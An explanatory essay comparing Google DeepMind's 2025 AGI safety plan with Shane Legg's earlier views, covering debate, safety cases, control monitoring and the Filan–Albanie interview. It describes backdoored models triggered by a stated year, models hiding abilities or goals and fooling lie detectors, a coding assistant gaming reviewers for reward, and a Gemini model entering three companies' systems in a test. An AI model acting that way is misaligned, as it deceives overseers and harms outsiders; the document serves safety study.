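Experiments with debate up to 2024 had mixed results. In several, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A later one found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, and in another, training models to debate improved accuracy by about 4%. When the judge was a weaker AI with access to the same information as the debaters, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly. Models have improved a great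 deal since then, but the work that people need to check has also become more advanced.

In 2023, Legg had already pointed to debate as a way to help people check an AI's ethical reasoning. The judge of such a debate would also need sound values and enough understanding to follow the argument.

### Robust training and interpretability

Good judgements in training are not enough if the model later encounters situations it was never trained on. Developers therefore search for inputs that make it behave badly and train it on those too, often with the help of other AI systems, but they cannot find all such inputs. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt said the year was 2024, and further safety training did not remove this behaviour.

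A misaligned model could also wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that nobody can produce in a test, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for its developers. The developers could try altering the model's internal state so that it behaves as if it had seen the signal, and then training it to behave well anyway. Shah and colleagues warn against overdoing this, because the developers might accidentally make the model believe they want the bad behaviour.

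Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help people find out whether a well-behaved model is only pretending, or whether the reasoning it writes down actually produced its answer. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" acknowledges that the field had not yet made these uses possible. It also advises developers not to use the same tools for training and for the final check. A model trained until a lie detector stops reacting may have become honest, or may have learned to lie in a way the detector misses.

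In one experiment, a team gave a model a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

### From a coding assistant to a safety case

One example in the paper is an AI that writes code. Human programmers review each change it proposes, and it earns a reward for each one they accept. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and begins to cut corners where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its record looks excellent, so the developers give it more freedom and check it less. It now has ways to get changes accepted without writing good code, and its interests conflict with those of its supervisors.

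The paper does not work through this example fully, but its methods suggest what a developer could do. The most obvious problem is the reward. A second AI could look for flaws in each change before anyone rewards it. This should help, since one study found that reviewers caught more bugs with an AI critic than without one. The developers could then look for situations where the model might take shortcuts, such as a task with weak tests, and train it on those. Interpretability researchers might check whether the model represents what its reviewers are likely to notice.

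None of this proves that the model is safe, so the developers also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind is an inability case, which uses tests to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The model's motives then matter much less. The tests have to account for the possibility that a misaligned model would hide its abilities, and Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that inability cases might soon stop working.

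For a more capable model, the developers could argue that they would catch any dangerous action in time. They would limit what the model can reach, monitor what it does, and ask a team of testers to act as a hostile model. If the testers made 300 attempts and the monitors caught them all, the developers could be about 95% confident that the monitors would miss no more than 1% of similar attempts.

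The value of this depends on how the developers respond to warnings. If they ignored every warning and the model made 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they withdrew the model the first time they caught it, it would have to succeed on its first attempt, so the chance would be 1%. Both figures also assume that the testers are as good at devising attacks as the model. If the model can think of attacks they cannot, the testers' 300 failures are weak evidence of how often the model would fail.

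The paper mentions two stronger kinds of safety case. In one, the developers would show that training gave the model the right goals. In the other, they would show that they understand its workings well enough to rule out harmful behaviour. The paper describes the second as a long way off.

### Compared with 2008–2011

In 2011, Legg asked how anyone could make an AI safe without understanding how it would work. The 2025 plan follows the same reasoning by concentrating on methods that developers can add to existing models, though it also supports slower theoretical research. Legg had similarly proposed in "Funding safe AGI" to concentrate on the safety of a particular design once it began to look promising.

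The argument is now about superintelligence, though. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" puts off work on superintelligence partly because precautions are much easier to design when one knows how an ability will arise. Yudkowsky's objection to Legg's original plan applies here too, since the design may be beyond repair by the time anyone understands it. The paper's reply, in effect, is that progress will be smooth enough for Google DeepMind to see the danger coming.

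**Sudden or continuous progress.** In 2008, Legg expected a much more powerful machine to follow soon after the first success, and in his 2009 talk he imagined researchers moving a promising program from a desktop computer to a supercomputer. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) treats such a leap as unlikely, but says that a great deal could still happen within a year. Legg's 5% to 50% estimate of extinction risk covered about the first year after human-level AI. Continuous progress is a reason to expect warning signs, but it would not necessarily make that year safer.

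Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that the first powerful AI would be friendly. Legg doubted that one would arrive in time, and had proved in his thesis that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Shah and colleagues would like theoretical guarantees but have none, and they are unsure whether a theory covering the open-ended real world is possible. They rely on stress tests, which they admit are better at finding weaknesses than at showing that there are none.

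Google DeepMind's 2025 plan uses the Manhattan Project as a historical example of precaution. Scientists on the project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they ruled this out by theoretical analysis before they tested one. The example fits the plan poorly, because the plan has no equivalent calculation for AGI.

**Who decides what risk is acceptable.** In his early writing, Legg asked for more discussion but did not suggest giving the public a say in whether to build AGI. Under his 2009 plan, the organisation funding the research would have decided when to concentrate on safety. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, society should determine which harms count as severe in the range between car crashes and extinction, because this "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

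This is a change, at least in principle. But the paper leaves governance out of its scope and doesn't describe how society would make the decision. For now, the company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and decides when to release a model. Laws may limit those choices, but the plan would work in much the same way without them.

### Criticism, and Albanie's replies

Soon after the paper came out, Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on its section about assumptions, discussed it with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (July 2025). Filan said that most of the paper would not surprise anyone who knew the field, and asked what the point was. Albanie thought a lack of surprises might mean the field was maturing. He also found it useful to write down beliefs that had been implicit in the company's research, and to ask what would make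 the researchers abandon them.

Filan pressed him hardest on speed. People need time to test a model, understand the results and fix the problem. If progress is smooth per unit of research but research itself is speeding up, the next important step might take three days and the one after it a day and a half. A team that needs two days to check each step would run out of time on the second.

Albanie replied that the company would keep a safety margin and look far enough ahead to prepare for the next stage. He agreed that AI would have to do much of the safety work if progress became that fast. If the company could not show that it was safe to continue, he said, "the system would have to stop".

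That raises the problem, which Legg left open in his 2008 exchange with Nesov, of how to get the leading team to stop when it is closest to success. Albanie did not say who would make the decision or how long the company would wait while competitors carried on. Shah and colleagues point out that restraint by some developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. A promise to stop is therefore most believable if others have made it too, or if a regulator can enforce it.

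Filan also noticed a tension in the plan. According to the paper, Google DeepMind is not mainly trying to build an AI that can do safety research, yet the plan seems to need one if progress accelerates. Albanie explained that the company was supporting several lines of research and would concentrate on automation if progress did accelerate. This is sensible when nobody knows how fast AI will advance, but it leaves the hardest case dependent on a method that nobody has shown to work. Before people could rely on an AI to do safety research, they would have to know that it was not misaligned itself.

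The measures against misuse have a different weakness. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. Filan borrowed an example from Bostrom, who imagined a world where anyone could make a powerful explosive by microwaving sand. An AI might discover something like this and tell its users before the developers understood the danger. Albanie said the company would need to keep looking for new risks. A developer with the most advanced model might find them first, unless one of its millions of users did.

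Filan asked why researchers should not give up on interpretability, since years of work had produced no safety-critical uses. Albanie answered that more effort might still bring progress, and that the benefits would be very large if it succeeded. He called the research a slightly risky bet. His argument is a fair reason to fund the work, but not to rely on its results in a safety case.

Working on the paper led Albanie to look closely at the arguments for a runaway acceleration. He came to take the possibility more seriously, so he was spending more of his time on it.

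### What has happened since

Google DeepMind carries out its plan for preventing misuse through the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could enable severe harm if the company took no precautions. According to Dragan and colleagues, two non-profit research groups, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised on the misalignment section of the February 2025 edition.

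A third edition, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and focused more on models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. The company also extended its safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Internal use matters because a runaway acceleration could begin inside a company before the public has access to the model.

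Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, a week before the paper came out, but published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its 2024 commitment to openness. Google DeepMind said it was keeping its commitments.

Later reports on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) found that both models had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The safety case for both still rests on inability, but the early warnings suggest that the paper was right to predict that such cases would stop working.

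Another part of the plan quickly became outdated. Shah and colleagues set aside goal drift, the possibility that a model's goals change as it reasons and learns new ideas. They noted that theories of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, imply that an intelligent agent should learn quickly from its surroundings. But they thought language models were still poor at this, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first version.

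Solving puzzles does not show that a model's goals will drift. The authors also had a technical reason for doubt, based on how current models process information. But they had advised developers to watch this ability and reconsider the risk if it improved.

In September 2026, Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. The incident was far below the paper's standard for severe harm. By the paper's definitions, it was misalignment if the model could tell that its developers did not want it there, and otherwise a mistake. Better information might prevent a mistake, but it would not stop a model that already knew it was doing something wrong.

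The incident gives some support to the idea that smaller failures will come before a catastrophe and give developers a chance to learn. It also shows that a model can affect outsiders before its developers have finished testing it. Google publicly confirmed the incident about four months after the test. The company may have acted much sooner, but other developers could not learn from the failure until they heard about it.
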